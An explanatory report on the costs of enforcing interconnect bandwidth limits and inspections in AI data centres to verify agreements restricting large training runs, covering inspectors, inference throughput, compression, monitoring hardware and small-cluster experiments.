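# What it costs to limit and inspect AI data centres: inspectors, inference efficiency, physical security and monitoring hardware

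## How bandwidth limits and inspections work, and what has to be paid for

An interconnect limit is a cap on the rate at which data can move between groups of AI chips in a data centre. The owner can still use the chips to answer users' requests with existing AI models, but training a large new model becomes extremely slow. Researchers have proposed such limits as a way for governments to check compliance with an agreement to restrict the training of powerful AI. A piece of network equipment imposes the cap. Confirming that it stays in place also requires inspectors, cameras, secured rooms and a search for hidden radios.

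### Why training needs fast links and inference does not

The chips are accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, which do the arithmetic of AI models much faster than ordinary computer chips. A model is a list of numbers called weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. Developers train a model by finding good values for its weights, then run the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference. Language models read and write text in tokens, units about the length of a short word or part of one.

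Training proceeds in steps. In each step the accelerators feed a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions of the next token with the real text, and boil the errors down to one number, the loss $L$. Then they work backwards through the model and compute, for every weight $w$, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. This quantity, $g = \partial L/\partial w$, is the gradient for that weight. The accelerators shift each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and start on the next batch. (Real training uses more elaborate update rules, but they start from the same gradients.)

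A single copy of the model would take far too long to get through the training text, so developers run many copies side by side and give each a different share of the batch. Each copy ends up with its own gradients. All the copies have to begin the next step with identical weights, so $N$ copies must first average what they have found:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

In ordinary training, the copies of a model exchange gradients at every step, one for each weight. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that each copy of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, must send about 1.34 terabytes of gradients per step and then receive the same amount back as averages.

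Model copies that only serve users have nothing to average, because each one handles its requests independently. Their traffic is text, for which Sarbakysh and Moskvin allow two bytes per token.

Within a single copy of a model, though, traffic is heavy during both training and inference. A large model does not fit on one chip, so operators spread each copy over dozens of chips, sometimes a hundred or more, which constantly pass intermediate results to one another. A tight cap on traffic between individual chips would severely slow inference as well as training, so the cap has to apply to traffic entering and leaving a whole group of chips.

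### Pods, a slow link and a switch

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a detailed scheme for limiting bandwidth and inspecting data centres. The operator declares its accelerators, and inspectors check the declaration in person. The operator then arranges the chips in pods, which are groups of chips connected by fast links. In the paper's example, each pod has 128 chips and internal links of at least 400 gigabits per second. All data entering or leaving a pod passes through special network equipment with a physical switch, which sets the connection to either its normal rate or a much lower one (1 megabit per second in the paper's worked example).

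The fast position exists because a model has to be loaded into the pod's memory, and at the low rate loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. The operator may therefore open the fast link at set times, perhaps once every 48 hours. A full set of gradients takes up about as much room as the weights, so a window long enough to load a model is also long enough to smuggle gradients through, although one exchange every two days would be of little use for ordinary training. To guard against this, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the operator first load the weights onto a server that the inspecting side trusts, and that the weights go on to the pod only after a check.

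Between visits, security cameras monitor the switches and cabling. Inspectors make random visits to check that nobody has rewired anything. Scher and Thiergart also want someone to monitor the supply chain for network equipment, since a cable sold as slow might be fast. A hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could be enough to join pods into one training run, so they raise the possibility of enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shell that blocks radio signals.

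In return, the inspectors never need to see code, weights or data. A network tap, by contrast, copies or fingerprints the traffic itself, and it still requires physical checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap for the edge of a data centre but does not solve the problem of secret communication devices.

Large training runs would still be possible, but Scher and Thiergart aim to make them take about 100 times as long, so that a three-month run would last 25 years. A pod could also still do any training that fits within it. The scheme depends on training continuing to work roughly as described above. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. This consists largely of inference, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a bandwidth limit would stop it.

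### From the Fixed Set to a retrofit

An early version of the idea comes from export control. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China and other countries. In the same rule (Federal Register, 2023), it asked the public for technical designs that might justify exempting some products. Its example was a set of up to 256 accelerators whose communication with anything outside the set was capped at 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. The department also asked how long it would take, and how much it would cost, to bring such a product to market.

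In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, whose subtitle repeats the department's wording almost exactly. They call their version "Fixed Set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that each chip is authorised to connect at high speed only with the other chips in its set. The chips check for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip on the network, and stop working if they find any. Accelerators in large clusters fail often enough that operators have to keep replacing them, and the 2025 paper lists how to admit a replacement securely as an open question. It also describes a looser alternative, in which a regulator could raise or lower the number of chips that may connect.

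Scher and Thiergart's report, published in November 2024 and posted to arXiv in June 2025, proposes putting the bandwidth cap in the network equipment instead of the chip, so that it works with accelerators already in use. Their illustrative limit is 8,000 times tighter than the one in the Commerce Department's example. They think the equipment could be ready in under two years, whereas new chips with stronger built-in security would take two to five years, including the time to replace the chips now in service.

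With a Fixed Set, most of the cost is in designing the chip, and few visits should be needed afterwards if the tamper-proofing holds. A retrofit needs little new engineering, but someone has to keep monitoring the building for as long as the agreement lasts.

### The prover and the verifier

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, borrow two terms from computer security for the parties to such an arrangement. The prover must show compliance, and is either a company or a government answering for the companies on its territory. The verifier checks that compliance, and may be a government body or a third party. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) used the same terms earlier for rules on AI training.

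The prover may be lying. The usual assumption is that it will cheat if cheating pays, but that it wants to avoid detection. Baker and colleagues draw a useful consequence from this. A prover who wants the lowest possible chance of detection will go for whichever part of the system is weakest, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at that weakest point. Suppose cameras would reveal 95% of attempts to rewire a pod, but a search for hidden radios would find only 20% of them. The regime then catches about 20% of competent cheats, and better cameras are money wasted. (Baker and colleagues add that a prover might also spread small violations over several points.)

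How much security to buy therefore depends on who the prover is. Scher and Thiergart assume it is a government that might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks. Much less security might be enough for a domestic company, which has fewer resources and more to fear from whistleblowers. A government that no longer minds being discovered can set its switches to the fast position, so the limit would not restrain it for long. Scher and Thiergart count this ease of reversal as both a weakness and a benefit, since it gives signatories a way out.

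### What the bill contains

Their report is more than 140 pages long but covers the cost of interconnect limits in one paragraph. It lists five kinds of cost and gives no figures. For another mechanism, a filter that screens a model's inputs and outputs, they do offer a guess of less than 10% of the cost of inference.

Scher and Thiergart write only that hiring inspectors would cost something. Their scheme relies on random visits, with cameras running between them, but they don't say how many inspectors or visits a site would need.

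Poorly set limits could make inference less efficient, either because the outside link is too slow for the requests and answers or because the pod is too small. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that around ten chips could hold some of the best models, but that efficiency kept improving with larger pods, perhaps up to 128 chips. That figure fits present hardware fairly well. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) reports that groups of GPUs with fast electrical links stop at about one rack, or 72 to 144 GPUs, and that links beyond the rack are much slower per GPU. A pod boundary at the edge of the rack would therefore fall where the network already slows down, although the existing links beyond it are still far faster than 1 megabit per second. The same paper describes optical links that would allow groups of more than 1,152 GPUs. An agreement that froze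 pods at 128 chips would give up any efficiency gains from those larger groups.

Physical security "could be expensive, depending on the necessary level", and the assumption of a state adversary suggests a cost towards the upper end. Ordinary data centre security keeps strangers out, but here the prover owns the building, so the verifier cannot rely on guards and badge readers that the prover controls.

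Scher and Thiergart expect the network and monitoring equipment to cost little to develop, because engineers could adapt existing products with few changes. That does not include the cost of buying and installing it. A site with 100,000 accelerators in pods of 128 has 782 pods, each with its own switch to install and monitor.

Finally, users might lose some services. Images, audio and video take up far more data than text, so the limit might force operators to stop generating them. Scher and Thiergart concede that this would be costly but think it "may be an acceptable cost given the high-stakes nature of the situation". They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that restates in its *Summary* of their work its view that building powerful AI under current conditions most likely kills everyone. Someone who thinks the danger is much lower could reasonably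 want an estimate of the loss first. Operators might be able to keep some of the service by having most pods handle only text while a few, under closer supervision, produce images, but this would require more inspection.

The paragraph omits two costs. One is delay, although the estimate of under two years appears just above the paragraph. The other is possible disruption to research. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that much chip use goes to experiments, which may not resemble ordinary training or inference, and a limit could hinder them. The lost value of the large models that nobody would be allowed to train is a cost of the ban itself, and would arise however governments checked compliance.

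### Measures and evidence

These costs are measured in different units. One-off spending is easiest to judge as a share of the data centre's upfront cost, which is everything the owner pays for the site, power supply, chips and network before the data centre starts running. Throughput lost is the percentage fall in tokens, images or other output per second from the same hardware. An operator who loses a fraction $f$ of throughput needs $1/(1-f)$ times as much hardware to make up for it, so a 10% loss means buying about 11% more hardware and a 20% loss means buying 25% more. Even a modest loss could easily cost more than the cameras. Services lost are those that users can no longer get at all. Staff per site counts inspectors and guards as full-time posts. Delay is the time before the system can operate, plus any time that chips stand idle while technicians rewire them.

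| Cost | Measure | Kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Staff per site | Precedents from arms control |
| Less efficient inference | Throughput lost | Calculations; experiments on small clusters |
| Physical security | Share of upfront cost; staff per site | Engineering designs for highly secure data centres |
| Network and monitoring hardware | Share of upfront cost; delay | Prices of existing parts; prototypes |
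| Blocked images, audio and video | Services lost | Traffic measurements; usage data |

The quality of this evidence varies. Prices of parts are firm, but they are for ordinary products that were not designed to withstand tampering by a state. Precedents have real budgets, but those budgets were for inspecting other things. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests that a body about the size of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, could monitor the very largest training runs, but its scheme has inspectors sampling records from individual chips, and monitoring pods might take more or fewer people. The calculations depend on the model and pod size assumed. The experiments are more direct but very small. Sarbakysh and Moskvin had four GPUs, and theirs is not an independent test of the proposal because Scher supervised the project. The evidence for versions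 of the cap inside the chip is mainly testimony from experts and chipmakers, some of whom would have to build it.

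## Calculations of how much bandwidth text inference needs

Researchers can use published figures for particular models to estimate how much throughput an operator would lose if a link were too slow or a pod too small.

### Llama 3.1 405B in pods of 128 chips

Scher and Thiergart worked through an example using Llama 3.1 405B on Nvidia's H100 accelerators. They chose pods of 128 chips because Meta used groups of that size for most of the model's main training run. Where they had to guess, they tried to understate the bandwidth needed for training and overstate the bandwidth needed for inference, so that their estimate of the gap would be cautious.

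With one gradient per weight at 16 bits each, a full set of gradients comes to about 812 GB. Meta's cluster finished a training step every 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send

$$\frac{812\ \text{GB}}{6.2\ \text{s}} \approx 131\ \text{GB/s}$$

and receive the same amount back.

For inference they count only text. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to give each one a number ($2^{17} = 131{,}072$). Meta reported that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 tokens of prompts per second. For 128 GPUs, that scales up to

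$$5{,}000 \times \frac{128}{16} \times \frac{17}{8} = 85{,}000\ \text{bytes/s},$$

or 85 KB/s. Writing answers is slower and would need only 17 KB/s, so they use the figure for reading. As a check, they also worked out how fast a pod took in text during training, and got 45 KB/s. Gradients therefore need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as tokens.

Scher and Thiergart allow for training methods that communicate 10,000 times less, which lowers the required bandwidth to 13.1 MB/s. Their illustrative limit of 1 megabit per second (125 KB/s) in each direction would slow even this kind of training about 100-fold. Inference at 85 KB/s fits under the limit, which is 47% higher.

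A cheat could also give each pod a few layers of one enormous model and pass intermediate results from pod to pod, which takes far less bandwidth than exchanging gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, with 5,000 16-bit numbers per token, the capped link would carry 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if better methods raised that a hundredfold. By comparison, Meta trained Llama at about 2.6 million tokens per second.

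Llama's weights would load in 16 seconds over the fast link, at 400 Gb/s, instead of 75 days over the slow link. Newer models can be larger. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) calculates that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, takes up roughly 1,490 GB at 4.25 bits per weight. Loading it over the slow link would take 138 days. An operator who wanted to switch a pod between models more often than the fast link opens could keep several approved models on drives inside the pod.

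### The same limit with DeepSeek-R1

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin made a similar estimate for DeepSeek-R1 on newer hardware. They assumed 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, 72 GPUs and two bytes per token, which comes to about 1.4 MB/s, or about eleven times the 2024 limit.

An operator limited to 1 Mb/s would have to slow the chips down to match the link. The link can carry 62,500 tokens per second at two bytes each, or about 870 for each of the rack's 72 GPUs. The rack would lose 91% of its throughput. The operator would need more than eleven times as much hardware to make up for it, so a badly set limit could easily be the most expensive part of the scheme.

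The Llama example works out at about 310 tokens per second per GPU, so the assumed rate rose about 32-fold in two years. Much of the increase comes from the model's design. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks ("experts"), and each token passes through only a few of them. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 is based, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights, so it needs about eleven times as much arithmetic per token. That leaves roughly a factor of three for better chips and software, though this split is approximate.

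The same model on the same chips can also need very different bandwidth limits, depending on how fast the operator chooses to serve each user. *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, a set of tests from May 2026 by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, includes results for R1 on a 72-GPU rack. Each GPU handled 14,659 tokens per second when users received about 18 tokens per second each, but only 1,149 when they received 164. At two bytes per token, the whole rack would need 2.1 MB/s in the slow, cheap mode and 165 KB/s in the fast one.

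Scher and Thiergart suggest smaller pods for operators who want higher throughput, since fewer chips produce less traffic. But with R1 running at 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, a 1 Mb/s link could support a pod of only six chips, which would be very inefficient for a model this large.

Raising the limit would be simpler. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose an alarm threshold of 1 to 10 Mb/s, and found that a hard limit of 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s) blocked the training runs in their small experiments. Even that hard limit is below their estimate for R1 inference. But a higher limit would restrain training less. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that R1's 1.34 TB of gradients would cross in each direction about every ten seconds. If training communicated 10,000 times less, as Scher and Thiergart allow for, it would need 13.4 MB/s. A limit of 1.4 MB/s would slow such a run only about ninefold, so three months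 of training would take a little over two years instead of 25.

It might be better to set separate limits for incoming and outgoing data, as Scher and Thiergart also recommend. Prompts are often much longer than answers. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports up to 11,056 tokens per second per GPU for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out per request. At that rate, a 72-GPU pod would receive about 1.4 MB/s but send only 177 KB/s. A pod in a training run has to send gradients as well as receive them, so a tight cap on outgoing data should slow training even if the incoming cap is fairly loose.

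### Packaging and compression

Two bytes per token is only possible if the link carries nothing but token numbers, which isn't how commercial services normally send text. When an answer appears word by word on a user's screen, the server typically sends each token in its own message, along with the message's ID, the time, the model's name and other metadata. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, counted 228 characters in an OpenAI-format message delivering the single token "Hello", and rounded this up to 250 bytes.

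Cankaya then scaled up DeepSeek's published figures for its own service to a unit of 256 GPUs, which would generate 385,000 tokens per second and send 96 MB/s. That is a small amount for Cankaya's purpose, a network tap at the edge of a data centre. A pod of 128 GPUs would send half as much, 48 MB/s, which is 385 times the 1 Mb/s limit. It is also well above the 13.1 MB/s that a low-communication training run needs, so a simple cap that let this traffic through would not block the training. A cheap solution is for the pod to send bare token numbers to a server outside it, which adds the labels.

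Compression would reduce the traffic further, although ordinary methods don't help much. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) says that gzip, a standard compression program, shrinks most text to about a third of its size. At around four characters per token, that is about 1.3 bytes per token, only slightly less than sending the token numbers would take.

A language model can do much better, because it predicts what comes next. If the model gives probability $p$ to the token that actually follows, a technique called arithmetic coding can store that token in about

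$$-\log_2 p \ \text{bits}.$$

A token that the model gave a 50% chance takes one bit to encode, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance takes about ten, so predictable text takes up very little space. Scher and Thiergart expect less than one bit per token. At one bit per token, the R1 rack would need 90 KB/s, which is under the 2024 limit.

One bit per token is probably too optimistic for prompts that people write. *LLMZip* (2023) reports 0.71 bits per character on a sample of English text, or about 2.8 bits per token, using a model with 7 billion weights. Today's models should compress text better. The assumption is more plausible for answers, because text written by a language model is usually easier for a similar model to predict. Rinberg and colleagues compress answers further, to about 3% of their original size, by having a model rewrite each one more briefly first, but the user then receives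 a different text.

| What crosses the link | Size per token | Traffic from an R1 rack | Multiple of the 1 Mb/s limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | 2 bytes | 1.4 MB/s | 11.5 |
| Text compressed with gzip | about 1.3 bytes | about 950 KB/s | 7.6 |
| Text compressed with a language model, at LLMZip's rate | about 2.8 bits | about 256 KB/s | 2 |
| Text compressed to 1 bit per token | 1 bit | 90 KB/s | 0.7 |

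Compressing text with a language model also takes extra computation, because both the sender and the receiver have to run the model on every token. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) explains that they must use the identical model, tokenizer and settings, or the text will not come back intact. On each side, a 7-billion-weight compressor would do about a fifth as much arithmetic per token as R1. Smaller compressors would need less computation but would save less space.

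Decompression is also slow, because the receiver needs each token before it can predict the next. This hardly matters for an answer that the user reads as it arrives. But a prompt of 140,000 tokens would take nearly five minutes to decompress at 500 tokens per second. The operator could split the prompt and decompress the pieces in parallel, but each piece would start without the context that makes the text predictable. It would probably be better to compress only the answers and allow a higher rate for incoming text.

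### How often the limit would need revising

A 47% margin would be gone in about three months if throughput per GPU kept growing as it did between the two estimates, and in about nine months if only the threefold gain from chips and software continued. New hardware can also bring sudden jumps. Ibarra and colleagues use measurements by the cloud company CoreWeave to compare Nvidia's new Vera Rubin rack with the previous generation's GB300 rack. On DeepSeek R1, the Vera Rubin rack produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at moderate speeds and about four times as many at 200 tokens per second per user.

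The verifier would have to review the limit at least once a year, and probably whenever an operator installed a new generation of chips or switched to a very different kind of model. Each time, it would also have to check whether training methods now needed less bandwidth, which might be a reason to tighten the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose their threshold mostly by running workloads and looking at the graphs. They would like a way to calculate limits without running every workload first, but nobody has published one.

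The existing calculations would not be enough for this. Each covers a single model, relies on public figures and assumes steady traffic. Scher and Thiergart extrapolated from 16 GPUs to 128, which they call a major source of error. They also found little public data about large inference clusters, and the companies whose models are used most don't publish their throughput.

Real requests also arrive in bursts. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe a test based on recorded sessions with coding agents, AI systems that write and run software over many steps. The median input was 140,000 tokens. At two bytes per token, one such input would occupy a 1 Mb/s link for more than two seconds, and if twenty were sent together, the last would finish arriving after about 45 seconds. Users could therefore notice delays even if the average load were well under the limit. Some of these questions can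 be answered by measuring traffic, though so far this has been done only on very small clusters.

### Why larger pods serve more tokens per chip

Even at the ideal data rate, a pod that is too small wastes chips. When a model writes an answer, the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Fetching a weight takes as long for one user as for fifty, so operators process many users' tokens together in a batch. Larger batches produce more tokens per chip, but each user waits longer for the next token. In one example from SemiAnalysis, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

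Mixture-of-experts models benefit from large groups of chips in a particular way. Suppose that $G$ chips share $E$ experts, that each chip brings $T$ tokens to every step, and that each token uses $k$ experts. In a typical batch, each chip has to fetch the weights of

$$\frac{E}{G}\ \text{experts}$$

and do about $Tk$ pieces of expert work. Adding more chips leaves the work per chip unchanged but reduces the fetching. It also frees memory, which the operator can use to serve more people at once.

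The advantage disappears when the batch is very small or very large. With one token per chip, each chip fetches only about $k$ experts however large the group is. With a very large batch, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, so fetching less saves little time.

*One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) shows this pattern on real hardware. The experiment spread the experts of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash over 8 GPUs and then over 64 in the same rack, which reduced the number of experts on each GPU from 48 to 6. At 128 tokens per GPU, the time for an expert layer fell from 182 to 103 microseconds. With one token per GPU, or with very large batches, the larger group did not reduce the work. The comparison is clean because only the group size changed, but it covers one part of the model, not the whole service.

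For a whole service, the best published comparison is SemiAnalysis' test of DeepSeek R1. It compared a rack of 72 GPUs that share fast links with servers of 8 GPUs each. Each GPU had 50 GB/s of bandwidth between servers, while a GPU in the rack had 18 times as much. The last column below gives the share of throughput lost by using the 8-GPU servers.

| Tokens per second per user | 72-GPU rack (tokens/s per GPU) | 8-GPU servers (tokens/s per GPU) | Throughput lost |
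|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 13% |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 26% |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 55% |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 77% |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 70% |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 23% |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | none |

How much an operator would lose therefore depends on the speed it sells. SemiAnalysis puts ordinary chat and reasoning services at 75 to 200 tokens per second per user, the range where the rack does best. But Ibarra and colleagues, writing for the same firm two months later, describe 150 as about 50% faster than the premium "fast mode" of leading models, which would put fast mode at around 100 and standard service below that. If so, the losses of 13% to 55% in the upper rows are more relevant than the peak of 77%. The peak is also less certain, because SemiAnalysis tested the rack at 91 and 164 tokens per second per user but interpolated its figure for 125.

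However, the servers in this test could still exchange data at 50 GB/s per GPU. A pod boundary around each server would remove that bandwidth, so the loss would be greater. The test does suggest that a rule allowing only 8 chips per pod would be expensive for most services.

Llama 3.1 405B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, also gains from a larger group of GPUs. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut* (2025) reports Nvidia's figure of nearly 50% more throughput per GPU in a 72-GPU rack than in an 8-GPU server. Nvidia also used a newer way of organising the work on the rack, so not all of the gain comes from the size of the group. Some published ratios are much larger, such as Nvidia's figure of up to 80 times as much throughput per megawatt from a GB300 rack as from an 8-GPU H200 server. That figure compares two generations of chips, so it doesn't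 show how much efficiency smaller pods would lose.

### What a pod boundary would cut

Serving a large model in 2026 involves much more internal traffic than Scher and Thiergart's example includes. Operators commonly split the work between two sets of machines. One set processes the prompts (prefill), which takes a lot of arithmetic, and the other generates the answers (decode), which mostly depends on fast memory. During prefill, the model computes a set of numbers for each token and uses them whenever it generates a new token. Operators store these numbers, known as the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. The prefill machines have to send the KV cache to the decode machines, and when a conversation continues, the system fetches the cache for the earlier part from storage.

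*DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this traffic at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The recorded coding sessions averaged 157 turns. The context at each turn averaged 32,700 tokens, of which only 429 were new, so the system could fetch the KV cache for 98.7% of the text instead of recomputing it. Each 8-GPU server had a storage link of up to 400 Gb/s, which was too slow for the servers that read prompts. Letting them also use the idle storage links of the servers that write answers raised throughput by up to 87% on work with no user waiting.

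A 1 Mb/s link would be far too slow to carry the KV cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 loads during inference. Wu and colleagues estimate that the model has to load about 22 GB of KV cache for every $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations. The 429 new tokens in a turn are less than 1 KB of text, but processing them takes about $0.03 \times 10^{15}$ operations, at two operations per token for each of the 37 billion active weights. This implies loading at least 0.7 GB per turn, which would take more than an hour and a half over the link.

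Without the stored KV cache, the pod would have to reread all 32,700 tokens at every turn, about 76 times as many as it reads with the cache. The storage servers must therefore be inside the pod with the accelerators, and each conversation has to return to the pod that holds its history. That makes it harder to spread users evenly over the pods, and nobody seems to have estimated the resulting loss.

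The text of the conversation should also stay inside the pod. Many programs send the full history with every request. At two bytes per token, that would be 65 KB per turn in DeepSeek's sessions, so a 1 Mb/s link could handle only about two turns per second for the entire pod. If a server outside the pod forwarded only the new tokens, the link could handle about 145 turns per second.

Splitting the experts of one model between pods would make inference impractically slow. In DeepSeek R1, the chips exchange data about 120 times for every token, because each of roughly 60 layers needs one exchange to send the token to its experts and another to collect the results. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* reports that R1 represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers. If just one copy of that list crossed the boundary in each exchange, at one byte per number, a single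 token would produce 860 KB of traffic, which the capped link would take about seven seconds to carry.

Each pod therefore has to hold a complete service: both sets of machines, all the experts and the stored conversations. Whether 128 chips are enough depends on the hardware. On its older H800 chips, DeepSeek used 32 GPUs for each unit that processed prompts and 144 for each unit that generated answers, according to figures Cankaya quotes. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* describes a DeepSeek-V3 deployment that used 320 GPUs just to generate answers, one for each of the 256 experts plus spare copies of the busiest. Neither deployment would fit in a pod of 128 chips, so DeepSeek would have had to use smaller groups and accept some loss of efficiency.

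Newer chips have more memory, and fewer of them are needed. In SemiAnalysis' tests on the 72-GPU rack, the most efficient set-ups for R1 used 24 to 44 GPUs in total. The Vera Rubin results suggest even more directly that a pod the size of a rack can serve R1 efficiently. CoreWeave's test rack had no fast network to other racks, but it still ran both stages of inference and spread the experts widely. However, CoreWeave used single requests of 8,000 tokens, so its test did not include long conversations with a stored history.

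Very long prompts are the clearest case for pods larger than a rack. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* simulates a model similar to R1 on up to 1,152 GPUs, connected either by today's kinds of link or by fast optical links throughout. The optical version read 128,000-token prompts up to 2.9 times as fast and million-token prompts up to 2.3 times as fast. It also had four times the bandwidth per GPU inside a rack, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of pod size. A rack-sized pod could still read a million-token prompt, but the user would wait longer for the answer to begin.

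## Experiments with limits on real hardware

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on a small cloud cluster. They recorded how much data two servers exchanged while generating text, images and video, and again while training models. The work came out of the Supervised Program in Alignment Research (SPAR), and MIRI's Technical Governance Team published it in July 2026.

### Two servers and four GPUs

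Each server was rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud and had two Nvidia A100 GPUs, an older model, with 80 GB of memory each. A 100 gigabit per second (12.5 GB/s) Ethernet link connected the servers. Each server represented a pod, and the link was the boundary between them.

A small program on each server read the network counters and sent them to a database every 15 seconds. The published graphs mostly show five-minute averages of about 20 samples each, which hide short bursts. A training exchange takes milliseconds, so traffic that looks like a steady 2 GB/s is a rapid series of bursts close to the full speed of the link.

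In their training experiments, Sarbakysh and Moskvin started from two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model. Both runs split a single copy of the weights across all four GPUs, so the servers had to exchange weights as well as gradients at every step. This extra traffic is far too small to explain the gap they found.

| Workload | Model | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|---|
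| Text | Llama 2 70B | about 10 KB/s on average |
| Images, 1024 × 1024 pixels | Stable Diffusion XL | peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Five-second videos | Wan2.2 | under 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |
| Training | Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 3.7B | 1 to 3 GB/s on average |

Training produced at least 100,000 times as much traffic as text generation. The gap was smaller for image generation, at about 1,400 to 4,300 times, though one graph's caption gives it as roughly tenfold, which doesn't fit the paper's other figures. Video generation needed less bandwidth than image generation because each clip took so long to compute.

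All three kinds of inference stayed below 1 MB/s once the model was in memory. Loading Llama 2 70B (140 GB at 16 bits per weight) through a 1 MB/s cap would take about 39 hours, so even this small cluster would need a fast link to load the model.

The image result depends heavily on the request rate. Sarbakysh and Moskvin sent one request every two seconds, so 700 KB/s works out to about 1.4 MB per image. At one request per second, the same images would have exceeded 1 MB/s. For a real service, the relevant figure is how many images its hardware can produce at full load, which the experiment did not try to measure.

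### Alerts and a hard limit

Based on these measurements, Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose two alert thresholds, a rate of 1 MB/s between the servers and a total of 2 GB in an hour.

Readings are taken only every 15 seconds, so a cheat could send data in short bursts between them without triggering the rate alert, but that data would still count towards the hourly total. One full set of 16-bit gradients for Llama 3.1 8B is about 16 GB, so 2 GB per hour is very little for ordinary training. The two also report that alerts on total volume are more reliable than alerts on momentary speed, which tend to be noisy.

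However, 2 GB per hour is an average of only 556 KB/s. At its peak rate, sustained, the image test would have exceeded 2 GB after about 48 minutes. The thresholds suit the short tests that produced them, but a busy image service on the same four GPUs might set off the alarm every hour.

A hard limit slows the traffic itself, while an alert only warns the verifier that something may be wrong. Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't say how long the training runs would take under their limit of 1 MB/s. If a run that normally sends 2 GB/s had to send the same data with 1/2,000 of the bandwidth, an hour of training would take about 83 days. The alert also detected a training run that used a method designed to communicate much less.

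The experiments didn't cover some kinds of training, such as LoRA, a common way of adapting a model by training a small set of extra weights. LoRA needs far less communication because there are far fewer gradients to exchange. The experiments also didn't cover scientific computing. A weather simulation spread over many servers may have to exchange data constantly, and a cap could make it unusable even though it has nothing to do with training AI.

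### What a couple of person-weeks buys

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that an engineering team could deploy simple monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks, with no capital expense. This is believable, because the monitor uses free, widely available software and servers already count the data passing through their network cards. The team would need to make some adjustments for each data centre's network layout. A monitor that took readings every millisecond would be a much larger project, which they say could significantly raise the cost of adoption.

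The paper's estimate covers only installation. Someone would still have to respond to alerts, identify false alarms caused by loading a model or a busy afternoon, and revise the thresholds when the workload changed. The paper gives no figure for this work or for how often false alarms would occur in normal use.

The larger problem is that the software runs on the prover's own machines. An operator with full control of a server can alter the readings before they leave it, or switch the limiter off. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable" and think an average software developer could defeat it without much effort. The prototype also monitors only the main network card and the internal connections between GPUs. It would not record traffic on a second network card or on the separate network that technicians use to manage servers.

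They suggest hardware attestation as a stronger option. A security chip in the server, or a protected area of the processor, would sign a statement that the approved monitoring software is running unaltered. This would make casual cheating harder, but it would not reveal a cable that the software doesn't monitor, and the verifier would have to trust the chip's maker.

Rival states are unlikely to have that trust. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that each side should distrust any chip it did not make itself, even after inspection. Each side should also distrust any software it relies on, unless it wrote the software or can prove mathematically that the software behaves correctly. Cankaya's target is for verification equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. A software-only limiter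 easily meets this target but provides almost no assurance against a government that wants to cheat.

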